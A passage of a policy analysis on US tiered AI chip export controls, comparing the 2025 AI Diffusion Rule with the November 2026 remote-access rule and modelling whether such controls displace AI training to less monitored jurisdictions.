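# Do tiered compute access regimes push risky AI development into less monitored jurisdictions?

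## Tiered access to AI chips and the question of leakage

A tiered access regime gives countries or companies different rights to AI chips depending on how much the rule-maker trusts them. The main example is American export control. Since 2022, the United States has kept most of its advanced chips from China. Close allies can buy them almost freely, while buyers in a changing list of other countries must first apply for a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

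One purpose of the rules is to keep the training of the most powerful AI models in places where an authority can monitor it and, if necessary, stop it. But the tiers may also push training to places with less oversight, because a company that cannot buy chips at home may instead train its model in a foreign data center or on rented or smuggled machines. Such leakage is development that regulators meant to prevent or monitor but that happens elsewhere because of their controls.

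### Why governments control chips

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute (computing power, here mostly that of specialized AI chips). Anyone with a dataset or an algorithm can copy it and send it abroad, but chips are harder to spread. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are suited to regulation. First, training a large model often takes thousands of chips in a data center that uses a lot of electricity, and such a facility is difficult to hide. Second, chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them from a buyer. Third, officials can count chips and add up their computing power. Fourth, a handful of companies dominate the hardest steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and making the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government that can regulate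 those companies can therefore restrict nearly everyone's supply.

The need for large clusters matters most for the question of leakage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, argued that nobody can train the most advanced models without such clusters, and that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models several-fold each year. If that is right, a control can miss many single chips and still prevent a frontier training run. But BIS had justified its earlier controls on the ground that a foreign military or intelligence service can use even a small number of chips, so how bad a leak is depends on whether the concern is frontier training or military and intelligence use.

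BIS sets its legal limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Lockwood's *peak FLOPS* puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. BIS places chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more under its strictest heading, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

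The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP each, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The newest rule, on rented compute, sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Researchers estimating a country's or company's compute more often use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak speed at 8-bit precision.

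The lowest tier is legally known as Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie counts 22 of them, including Russia, Iran and North Korea but also Haiti and the Central African Republic. China is the member that matters for frontier AI. Macau is not on the list, but BIS treats it the same way for these purposes.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a license to send advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. In October 2023 it extended the chip controls to more countries, and to companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau wherever they operate. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS's *Department of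 Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the new administration was dropping the rule and had told officials not to enforce it. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the control on China by having officials judge applications to ship Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips there case by case, instead of presuming refusal. In November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced licenses for foreign data centers that rent out significant compute to companies from Group D:5 or Macau, added a license requirement for five more countries, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

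### Four channels

A developer shut out by the tiers can get compute in four ways. It can build a data center in a country that can still import chips freely, usually through a subsidiary or shell company. It can rent chips that someone else owns. It can get smuggled chips, which requires diversion, where someone declares one destination to the seller or licensing authority and ships to another. Or it can use chips made outside the controls, which in practice means Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend series.

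None of this surprised the rule-makers. Sastry and colleagues, who argue for governing AI through compute, list "diversion, evasion, circumvention, and decoupling" among the problems that such governance invites. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), American officials were already worried about foreign cloud services and shell companies when they widened the controls in 2023. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS cited credible press and other public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries abroad. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the November 2026 rule as closing a loophole that let Chinese companies remotely use advanced chips they could not buy for use in China. These channels exist, but how much compute passes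 through each of them is much harder to establish, and a BIS rule against a channel is poor evidence of its size.

The channels also differ in legal status. Smuggling is a crime. Purchases by a subsidiary abroad have required a license since November 2023. The requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered, even if the buyer is in an unrestricted country. BIS repeated this in guidance of May 31, 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* summarizes. Renting was the gap in the rules. In the new rule, BIS makes assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls significant but contestable, so the legality of rentals before November 2026 is in some dispute.

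### Three places behind one word

A single training run often falls under three jurisdictions, although the phrase "less monitored jurisdiction" implies only one. Suppose a Chinese company rents two thousand Nvidia H100s in a Malaysian data center and trains a model on them remotely. The Malaysian government can inspect the data center and decide whether it gets electricity. Chinese authorities have power over the developer's staff and managers, and over what it may release in China. The US government can set conditions on the rental, even between two Asian companies, because US export law also covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology and continues to apply after the first sale.

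Whether this development has left China depends on what is being counted. An analyst who maps data centers will count it as Malaysian compute, while one who lists AI developers will count a Chinese lab that never moved. A US official will see American chips that are still within reach of US law. Since November 2026, that official has been able to require a license, because two thousand H100s come to about 32 million TPP, well above the threshold. All three are correct. Much of the disagreement over leakage comes from people using different counts without saying so, and a figure for "offshore" compute means little unless readers know whether it refers to the location of the chips, the developer's home country, or the country whose law applies.

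The channels combine the three places in different ways, taking a Chinese developer as the case:

| Channel | Where the chips stand | Who holds them | Whose technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center built elsewhere | A third country | A subsidiary or shell company | American |
| Rented chips | A third country | A cloud or data center company | American |
| Smuggled chips | Mostly China | The developer or a Chinese reseller | American |
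| Chips made outside the controls | Mostly China | The developer or a Chinese cloud company | Chinese, in part with foreign tools |

Location data does not distinguish the top two rows. In the bottom two, the chips are in China, where the United States has little practical ability to monitor them, whatever its legal powers. American authorities lose more visibility there than in the Malaysian case, although nothing has moved "offshore" in the ordinary sense.

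### What would make the answer yes

Tiered access pushes risky AI development into less monitored jurisdictions only if development moves, the tiers cause the move, the destination has less oversight, and the development is risky.

AI chips can move to another country without AI development moving there. A new data center in Malaysia, for example, may serve local banks or run finished models for nearby customers rather than train new ones. Shipping records and rental contracts can help trace chips and money, but they don't show what the chips were used to compute.

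Causation is harder to establish. A Chinese company with customers in Southeast Asia has reasons to use a data center there under any export regime, and China would surely have tried to build its own chip industry without American pressure, though perhaps less urgently. Only activity that the controls caused counts as leakage. The leakage rate is the compute regained through other channels because of a control, divided by the compute the control denied. Suppose a control denies a country's developers 100,000 H100e, and they get back 30,000 through renting and smuggling that they would not otherwise have done. The leakage rate is then 30 percent. Both amounts depend on what would have happened without the control, which nobody can observe.

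In the invented case, the control pushes some of the developers' compute elsewhere, but it also leaves them with 70,000 H100e less than they would have had. Showing that controls displace development therefore would not settle whether they are a good idea, because that also depends on how much one values slowing the developers relative to seeing what they do.

Oversight means an authority's ability to see, test, set conditions on or stop AI development. That authority may be the chips' country of origin, the host state or the developer's home state. Whether a jurisdiction is "less monitored" therefore depends on who is monitoring and which jurisdiction it is compared with. Without the American controls, the two thousand H100s in the Malaysian example would probably have been in China. An American official can find out more about a data center in Malaysia than about one in Inner Mongolia,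 so for that official the controls have moved the development to a place with more oversight. For a Chinese regulator, the same move may well have reduced oversight.

The remaining condition is that the development be risky. BIS names weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses it fears. Its November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers and posts for social media users, because they do not pose the same threat. An online shop that trains its recommender abroad because of the tiers would therefore meet every other condition but not this one. Compute is the usual proxy for risk because frontier models need so much of it, but the proxy is imperfect. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialized models with dangerous capabilities may need little compute, in which case their developers might never have to look for a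 way around the tiers.

### A regime that never ran

No one has been able to observe a full three-tier regime in operation, which would be the best test. The AI Diffusion Rule formally took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. BIS dropped the rule before the compliance deadline. It had intended to count shipments toward the country caps from January 13, so some buyers may have changed their plans during those four months in anticipation of the full regime.

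The evidence has to come from partial controls instead: the near-ban on exports to China since 2022, the license requirement since 2023 for exports to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and the BIS policy since January 2026 of considering sales to China case by case. The rule on remote access is too new to provide much evidence. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and data centers that already served Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license.

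Nvidia and Oracle fought the AI Diffusion Rule, and its industry critics predicted that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Officials replied that China did not have many chips to spare for export, the Carnegie Endowment reports. Neither prediction has been tested, because no one has observed a middle tier under a cap. Experience with China is a doubtful guide to how companies in capped countries would behave, because a Chinese lab facing a near-ban has a far stronger motive to evade the controls than an Indian or Polish company whose country could import up to 50,000 advanced chips.

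## What the tiered rules require

The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule never bound anyone, but its text details how a government could use chip exports to decide where frontier AI gets trained. That rule was mostly about where large clusters of chips are located, whereas the rule that replaced it in November 2026 is mostly about who uses them.

### The three tiers of 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started with a rule that sellers would have needed a license to ship an advanced chip to any country, including Britain and Japan. It then wrote exceptions for the buyers it trusted. Even where BIS meant to approve nearly every application, American officials would have learned from the paperwork where the chips were, who had them and what they were for.

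Eighteen allies shared the top tier with the United States: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS picked places whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose companies it expected to use advanced AI in the common interest of the United States and its partners. A company in one of these places could buy chips without a license or a cap as long as its ultimate parent company was also in the top tier, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company would not have qualified.

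Top-tier buyers also had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the tier, or rent those companies enough compute to train a closed model with 10²⁶ or more operations. Operations are the calculations performed during training, and 10²⁶ was BIS's threshold for the most advanced models. The 2025 rule therefore already covered rented compute, but only at the scale of a frontier training run. Once a buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the buyer had to send BIS a copy of the certificate.

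BIS left the rules for the bottom tier (Country Group D:5 and Macau) unchanged. It continued to presume that it would deny licenses for shipments to those places and to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there.

Every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Malaysia, fell into the middle tier. Buyers in these countries could place small orders, apply for a license under a country cap, or become a validated end user, a company that BIS approves in advance in return for security and reporting commitments. These routes allowed very different quantities, which the table converts to H100s at 15,824 TPP each.

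| Limit for middle-tier buyers | TPP | H100s (about) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company and year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap on licensed chips, through 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| The same cap, doubled for governments that gave security assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| Approved company, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Approved company, per country, late 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
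| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no license, only notice to BIS. The seller had to ship directly to the company that would own the chips, without a distributor, and that company had to certify that it had not used up its annual allowance. BIS planned to count only licensed chips toward the country cap, so small orders would not have used any of it. Thirty companies in one country, each ordering the maximum, would have imported more compute in one year than the cap allowed the country's licensed buyers in three years.

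Larger buyers without approved status would have had to apply for a license. BIS would have approved applications by default until the country reached its cap, then refused the rest. Chips that broke, got lost or left the country would have made room under the cap for new ones.

A middle-tier company could avoid the country cap by becoming a "national" validated end user. It had to adopt security measures, disclose its business ties to governments and militaries in the bottom tier, and pass a review by several US agencies. An approved company received its own limit in each country where it operated, separate from the country cap. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, so three in Malaysia could together have held some 810,000 H100s by the end of 2026, about sixteen times the country cap.

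The phrase "country cap" is misleading because the cap limited only buyers who had not gone through a security review. BIS wrote that the cap would encourage companies to qualify for approval. For large companies, access would have depended in practice on whether they accepted American conditions, though critics tended to describe the rule as a quota on whole nations. This affects leakage because a company that wanted more chips could get them either by accepting more oversight or by evading the rule.

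### How BIS meant to hold frontier training in trusted places

BIS wanted the clusters needed for the most advanced models "built in destinations that pose comparatively low risks of diversion or misuse." To that end, several provisions restricted friendly companies as well as suspect ones.

Location limits applied to companies with "universal" validated end user status, which was open to companies from the top tier. One approval let such a company build data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier, as long as it gave BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. But it could put no more than 25 percent of its AI compute outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that tier. An American company also had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States.

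An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia, so it would have needed at least four such countries to use its full allowance. Because the limits are percentages of the company's total, the permitted amounts would have grown with the company. A very large company could therefore have built a very large cluster in Malaysia under the 7 percent limit, as long as the cluster was small relative to what the company had in the top tier.

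BIS based the limits for national validated end users on a delay rather than a ratio. It set them at the cluster size it thought would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models needed, so the limits in the table rise eightfold in three years. An approved company in India could have trained models comparable to the best from a year earlier. BIS argued that the delay would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop safety measures before the largest clusters and most advanced models spread around the world. This argument is about AI risk in general, so it doesn't depend on chips reaching a hostile military.

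BIS also controlled the export of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model and strip out its safeguards. Exporters would have needed a license to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and BIS would have refused by default if the destination was outside the top tier. An exception let companies headquartered in the top tier store weights in middle-tier countries if they met security conditions. The control also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so a developer could not avoid the export limits by training in a middle-tier country.

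The control on model weights had two large gaps. First, it exempted models with published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best published one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one available for free. At the time, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Second, the control did not cover remote use of finished models, so a customer in any country could keep using an American model through an app or API.

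The well-known country cap restricts AI training less than one might expect. TPP divided by 16 gives operations per second at 16-bit precision, in trillions, so 790 million TPP is about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If a country put its whole allowance in one cluster and ran it at full speed, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. Chips rarely sustain even half their peak speed in training, so two months is more realistic. BIS wrote that the cap would let middle-tier buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier." The cap could keep them short of the frontier only if the frontier soon moved well past 10²⁶ operations, as BIS expected, or if the country's chips were spread among many owners.

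### What BIS did between the two rules

After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that period which parts still applied, because some of them had only restated older BIS guidance. In 2026, BIS made two decisions with opposite implications for the bottom tier.

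Under the January 2026 policy, officials decide case by case whether to allow shipments of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. They can still refuse every shipment, but the bottom tier is no longer closed in principle to chips of that class. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it uses the same processor, with more and faster memory. The policy did not extend to more powerful chips such as Nvidia's B200.

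The guidance of May 31, 2026 restated the existing license requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The requirement depends on the nationality of the buyer's ultimate owner, regardless of the buyer's own nationality or where the chips will be located.

Together, the two decisions change the incentives slightly. A Chinese developer that can get a license for H200s at home has less reason to set up a shell company in Singapore. The January policy does not help a developer that wants B200s, and the guidance restates that a subsidiary cannot lawfully buy them without a license either. Renting them was the remaining option until November 2026.

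### The November 2026 rule

Export controls had not covered renting computing power. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. So when it restricted AI chips in 2022, a data center in a third country could still sell computing time on them to a Chinese company that could not have bought the chips.

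The new rule keeps most of that reading but attaches the control to the hardware. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know the data center will give companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau access to a "significant" amount of compute. Indirect access counts, as does access by a company whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, at one data center or across several linked ones.

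The control still applies after a chip is sold. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount of their capacity to Chinese customers, the owner or operator needs a license for the change, even if it had no part in the original purchase. The control also covers chips built into foreign-made servers. Export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review license applications case by case.

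Data centers that already supplied such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that keep supplying them without one "face future export restrictions," which would cut them off from new American chips. That is a serious threat to a growing cloud company, but a weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems is hard to apply. Recommenders run on the same chips as language models, so a data center has to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is.

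The rule also requires exporters to get a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if exporters report the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly. The exemption covers only the five-country license, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a license to rent a significant amount of compute to Chinese customers.

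BIS also made it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. A foundry has to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip unless someone shows otherwise, and designers in countries that face a license requirement now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence," or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence." The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in a footnote that the change follows an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip like the H100, and no provision depends on whether a model is smarter than people. Oddly, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

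### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The threshold of about 760 H100s equals about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which each have a TPP of about 36,000. The threshold will allow fewer and fewer chips as chips improve, unless BIS raises it.

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen rents 200 B200s at a site in southern Malaysia and another 200 from the same operator on a nearby Indonesian island. Each site supplies 7.2 million TPP, which is below the threshold, so the operator needs no license to serve this customer if the sites run separately. But if the operator has networked them to share work and replicate data as a single system, they count as linked data centers. Their combined 14.4 million TPP exceeds the threshold, and the operator needs a license for both.

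A developer could stay below the threshold by renting from many unconnected sites. This would help little with a single large training run, because the chips must constantly exchange results and connecting the sites would bring them under the rule. Running a finished model for customers is much easier to split across sites, so the threshold is likely to restrict training more than use.

The 12 million TPP threshold is far below frontier scale. At 16-bit precision, it equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A data center of that size, running at full capacity, would need more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ operations that BIS used as its frontier line in 2025. Chinese companies can therefore rent far less computing power at one site without a license than they would need to train a leading model. Whether this limit holds in practice depends on how well operators can identify the company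 behind a customer and whether they are willing to do so.

The old country cap was about 66 times the new threshold, but it covered all the licensed chips that buyers in a middle-tier country could install through 2027, regardless of use. The threshold covers only what one data center, or a linked group of them, supplies to companies from the bottom tier. A Malaysian data center with 50,000 H100s and no Chinese customers is far below the threshold, though the owner would have needed a license to import the chips.

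The rules still treat renting and buying differently. The Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a license to buy a single H100, but it can rent 750 of them in a nearby data center without one. The two also differ for larger quantities of the newest chips. BIS reviews applications to supply Chinese companies from foreign data centers case by case, and its summary of that policy doesn't distinguish between chips, whereas its January policy for shipments to China covers chips only up to the H200 class. On paper, a Chinese developer that wants B200s therefore has a better chance of a license if the chips are in Malaysia than if they are in China. BIS may refuse both. If it does grant licenses for chips abroad, part of the movement offshore will not be evasion, because the American government will have approved it and can attach conditions.

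The wording also appears to let a Chinese company rent chips that stay in the United States. The license requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and BIS describes its target as "overseas data centers."

### Tiers without caps

BIS presents the November 2026 rule partly as the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, and much of the old structure is gone. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that welcomes the repeal, lists among the deletions the country caps, the top-tier and small-order exceptions, the data center version of validated end user status and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster points to two provisions that remain, an exception for companies that make or develop chips and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Without that jurisdiction,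 the new control on data centers would have little legal basis.

The result is still a tiered access regime, in which a country's access to chips depends on how far Washington trusts it. Group D:5 and Macau are at the bottom. The next tier contains the five newly named countries and others, such as the United Arab Emirates, whose older license requirements the rule restores. Everyone else can import without a license, provided the chips are not meant for Chinese companies or another prohibited purpose. BIS has dropped the quota and the advance approval that let a company exceed it.

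| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company at home | Small orders, then the country cap or approved status | No license |
| Malaysian company at home | The same as in Poland | License, with no published cap |
| German company building in Malaysia | Up to 7 percent of its compute, if approved | License, with no published cap |
| American company building in Malaysia | Up to 7 percent of its compute, if approved, with at least half kept at home | No license, with monthly reports |
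| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | License, with refusal presumed | License |

Under the 2025 rule, a country faced a cap unless it earned a place on the list of trusted allies, which did not include Poland. The 2026 rule lets a country import freely unless BIS considers it a risk. This is a large relaxation for most of the old middle tier. The effect on Malaysia is harder to judge, because the 2025 rule offered a known amount and a presumption of approval, while the new rule leaves the amount to officials.

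The new rule also ranks companies by nationality more openly than the old one did, at least in the five named countries. In 2025 a German or Japanese company could get the same approval as an American one to build data centers in the middle tier, although only American companies had to keep half of their compute at home. Now only American companies are exempt from the license requirement in the five countries.

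The lower boundary is meant to move. BIS writes that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Those countries may face import restrictions, new license requirements, or a downgrade in the US export control regime, and the foreigners involved may face blacklisting or temporary export bans. In 2026 a government can therefore lose free access if it fails to police its data centers. The 2025 rules also tried to make host governments supervise compute for the United States, but they offered a reward, letting a government double its country's cap by giving security assurances. The 2026 threat covers every country these penalties could hurt, including countries that have never had a license requirement.

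The change that most affects where frontier models are trained concerns companies that nobody suspects of diversion. The 2025 rule would have required an approved company to keep at least three quarters of its compute in the top tier, and its license requirement would have let BIS see chip sales almost everywhere. Neither provision remains. An American company can now put most of its chips in Malaysia and train its best model there. As long as it keeps Chinese customers below the threshold, the rule requires only a monthly report on the shipments.

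## Theory: when access tiers move development and when they stop it

A rule that denies a developer chips in one place can end a project, shrink it or push it elsewhere. The outcome depends mostly on how much the alternatives cost and whether they also use chips the rule-maker controls.

### The regulatory flight argument

Sastry and colleagues use "regulatory flight" for the movement of activities to less heavily regulated jurisdictions. In their two examples, American chip controls encourage other countries to build a chip supply chain without American inputs, and rules that make cloud companies monitor their customers may lead those customers to prefer whichever company can monitor them least. Customers can change cloud companies quickly, but a new supply chain takes many years to build. Sastry and colleagues do not say which measures regulatory flight would weaken most.

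In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies keep records of large customers, verify their identities, report the biggest training runs and cut off developers that break the rules. They expect this scheme to work less well if only one country adopts it, because customers and cloud companies would have a reason to move to places with weaker rules. The stricter country would lose market share and, with it, some of its ability to monitor AI development. Remote access makes moving easier. Some governments might keep their rules light to attract the business, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes.

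Heim and colleagues also expect the customers who leave to be more likely to be malicious actors or high-risk projects, because these have the most to gain from less scrutiny. A bank that trains a fraud detector loses little by reporting it, but a developer that expects to fail a safety review may lose the whole project. Even a small outflow could therefore include much of the development officials most wanted to monitor. This argument is theoretical. The researchers call for work on the elasticity of the compute market, meaning how strongly customers respond to changes in price and rules, but don't estimate it.

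Sastry and colleagues apply the argument to chip controls and monitoring rules, while Heim and colleagues apply it only to the oversight of cloud companies and their customers. The difference matters because a reporting duty on American cloud companies doesn't bind a foreign competitor, but an export control on chips can reach the competitor's data center too. Heim and colleagues suggest using access to chips to keep development from moving to countries with less oversight. Under their "club approach," countries would get the most advanced chips only if they adopted common oversight standards, just as access to the American banking system depends on following international rules against money laundering. They warn that this could hurt the American chip industry, and that it works only while the United States and its partners lead in chip hardware.

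*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argued earlier for keeping access easy, on the grounds that developers who can readily use American clouds come to rely on American technology, have less reason to build their own, and stay within reach of American regulation. The club approach depends on the same reliance, but it also needs a credible threat of denial. Each time the United States carries out that threat, it gives the excluded country a reason to rely less on American technology.

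Companies that want lighter rules also have a reason to exaggerate how easily they could move to another jurisdiction, though that doesn't make their warnings false. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight, and treats such warnings as part of an industry case against safety rules. It calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth.

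### Evidence that restriction displaces demand

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) goes further and argues that displacement is already visible. The paper is mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but some of its evidence comes from chip controls. Gomes claims that restriction "without governed alternatives" moves activity from partly auditable places to places with minimal oversight. A governed alternative might be a monitored cloud with subsidized access. Gomes expects this would keep a larger share of users where they can be monitored, though not those set on avoiding oversight.

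The evidence is weaker than the claim. Gomes quotes Sastry and colleagues on how developers are likely to get around controls, which largely restates the hypothesis. The US Justice Department also broke up a smuggling network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early 2025 analysis from a Washington think tank, prices 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, the network moved about 6,400 chips. The case shows that smuggling happens on a serious scale, but nobody can calculate a leakage rate from it without knowing how many chips the control kept out of China.

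Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom said their organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Whether workers ignore an employer's ban on certain chatbots has no bearing on where anyone trains a model. Finally, Gomes cites Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025. But American export rules did not cover published models, so their growth is poor evidence of what happens when a government restricts them.

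This supports the modest claim that some people get around some restrictions. To show net displacement, Gomes would need to compare the activity that moved with the activity that stopped and with the activity that would have moved without the restrictions.

### A simple location model

Suppose a developer can carry out a training run at home or offshore. It goes offshore when:

**offshore rent + moving costs + expected penalties < price of equal compute at home**

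Expected penalties are the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the developer would then lose. "Equal compute" means enough chips to do the same job, so if chips at home are slower, the price of training there includes the extra chips needed. If training at home and training abroad would both cost more than the model is worth to the developer, it trains a smaller model or none.

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, for a run worth $60 million to a developer in the bottom tier.

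| Controls | Cost at home | Cost offshore (rent + moving + penalties) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25 + 8 + 0 = 33 | Trains at home |
| Near-ban on chips for the home country | 50 | 25 + 8 + 0 = 33 | Moves offshore |
| Near-ban, plus a control on offshore rental | 50 | 25 + 8 + 20 = 53 | Trains at home on smuggled or domestic chips |
| Both, with stricter enforcement everywhere | 65 | 25 + 8 + 30 = 63 | Trains a smaller model or none |

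In this example, the near-ban moves the run offshore without changing its size. The control on rental then brings the run back to the developer's home country, where American officials can see least. The controls stop the project only when every route costs more than $60 million. A partial regime can leave officials with less oversight than a looser one, even though each added control raises the developer's costs.

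Tiers affect every term. The near-ban on exports to China raises the home price because legal chips become scarce and smugglers charge extra for the risk they take. Licenses under the January 2026 policy on H200s would lower that price. The AI Diffusion Rule would also have eased access for some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia. These buyers had needed a license for any controlled chip, and the rule would have given them the small-order allowance.

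A cap on a middle-tier country makes chips scarcer there and should raise rents, but it can also change who runs the data centers. Operators in Malaysia had borrowed heavily to build sites for the newest chips. CSIS expected that a delay in getting approved status would leave them with loan payments and empty racks, and that they would probably lease the space to large cloud companies that already had approval. The compute would then have stayed in Malaysia but under a company with security and reporting duties to the United States, a change that counts of chips by country would not show.

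The cost of moving depends on whether the developer also has to change chips. A developer that rents Nvidia chips in another country can keep its staff where they are and use the same software. Switching to Huawei chips is harder. CSIS lists migrating data, retraining staff and rebuilding applications among the costs, and expects these costs to grow the longer a customer stays with American suppliers.

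Expected penalties often fall on someone other than the developer. The November 2026 rule puts the risk on data center owners, who can charge a Chinese customer more to cover it or turn the customer away. For rentals below the rule's threshold, the expected penalty is close to zero. Heim and colleagues add that disguising a large training run makes it less efficient. When a run costs tens of millions of dollars, that lost efficiency alone may deter many attempts.

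The model leaves out governments that will pay for independence. If the Chinese government subsidizes domestic chips because it wants a secure supply, a Chinese developer may stay in China even when Malaysia would be cheaper without the subsidy.

### What a leakage rate conceals

The leakage rate measures how much of the denied compute developers regain, but not who oversees it. To illustrate why this matters, suppose a control denies developers 100 units of compute at a site where authorities oversee 20 percent of the activity. The developers regain 25 units at another site, where authorities oversee 10 percent, and a further 15 units that nobody oversees.

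| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 40 |
| Overseen | 20 | 2.5 |
| Unmonitored | 80 | 37.5 |
| Share overseen | 20% | 6.25% |

The leakage rate is 40 percent. A supporter of the control can say that it cut unmonitored compute by more than half, while a critic can say that it pushed development to less monitored places, because average oversight fell from 20 percent to about 6 percent. Both are right, and more data about this control would not settle the argument because they already agree on all the numbers.

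If the danger grows with the amount of compute that developers can use unseen, the control reduces it, because that amount falls from 80 units to 37.5. But officials now see only one eighth of what they used to see, which matters more if they mainly want to know what the developers are capable of. An intelligence agency and an export control office could therefore reasonably judge the same policy differently.

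The critic's case is stronger if oversight was already good. With the same leakage, a control on a site where authorities already oversaw more than 62.5 percent of activity would increase the total amount of unmonitored compute, because fewer than 37.5 units were unmonitored before. If authorities oversaw only the original 20 percent, the leakage rate would have to exceed about 85 percent for that to happen, assuming the same mix of destinations. It is therefore much easier to lose oversight by restricting a well-monitored cloud than by restricting data centers in a country where American officials see little.

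### Why scattered compute does not add up

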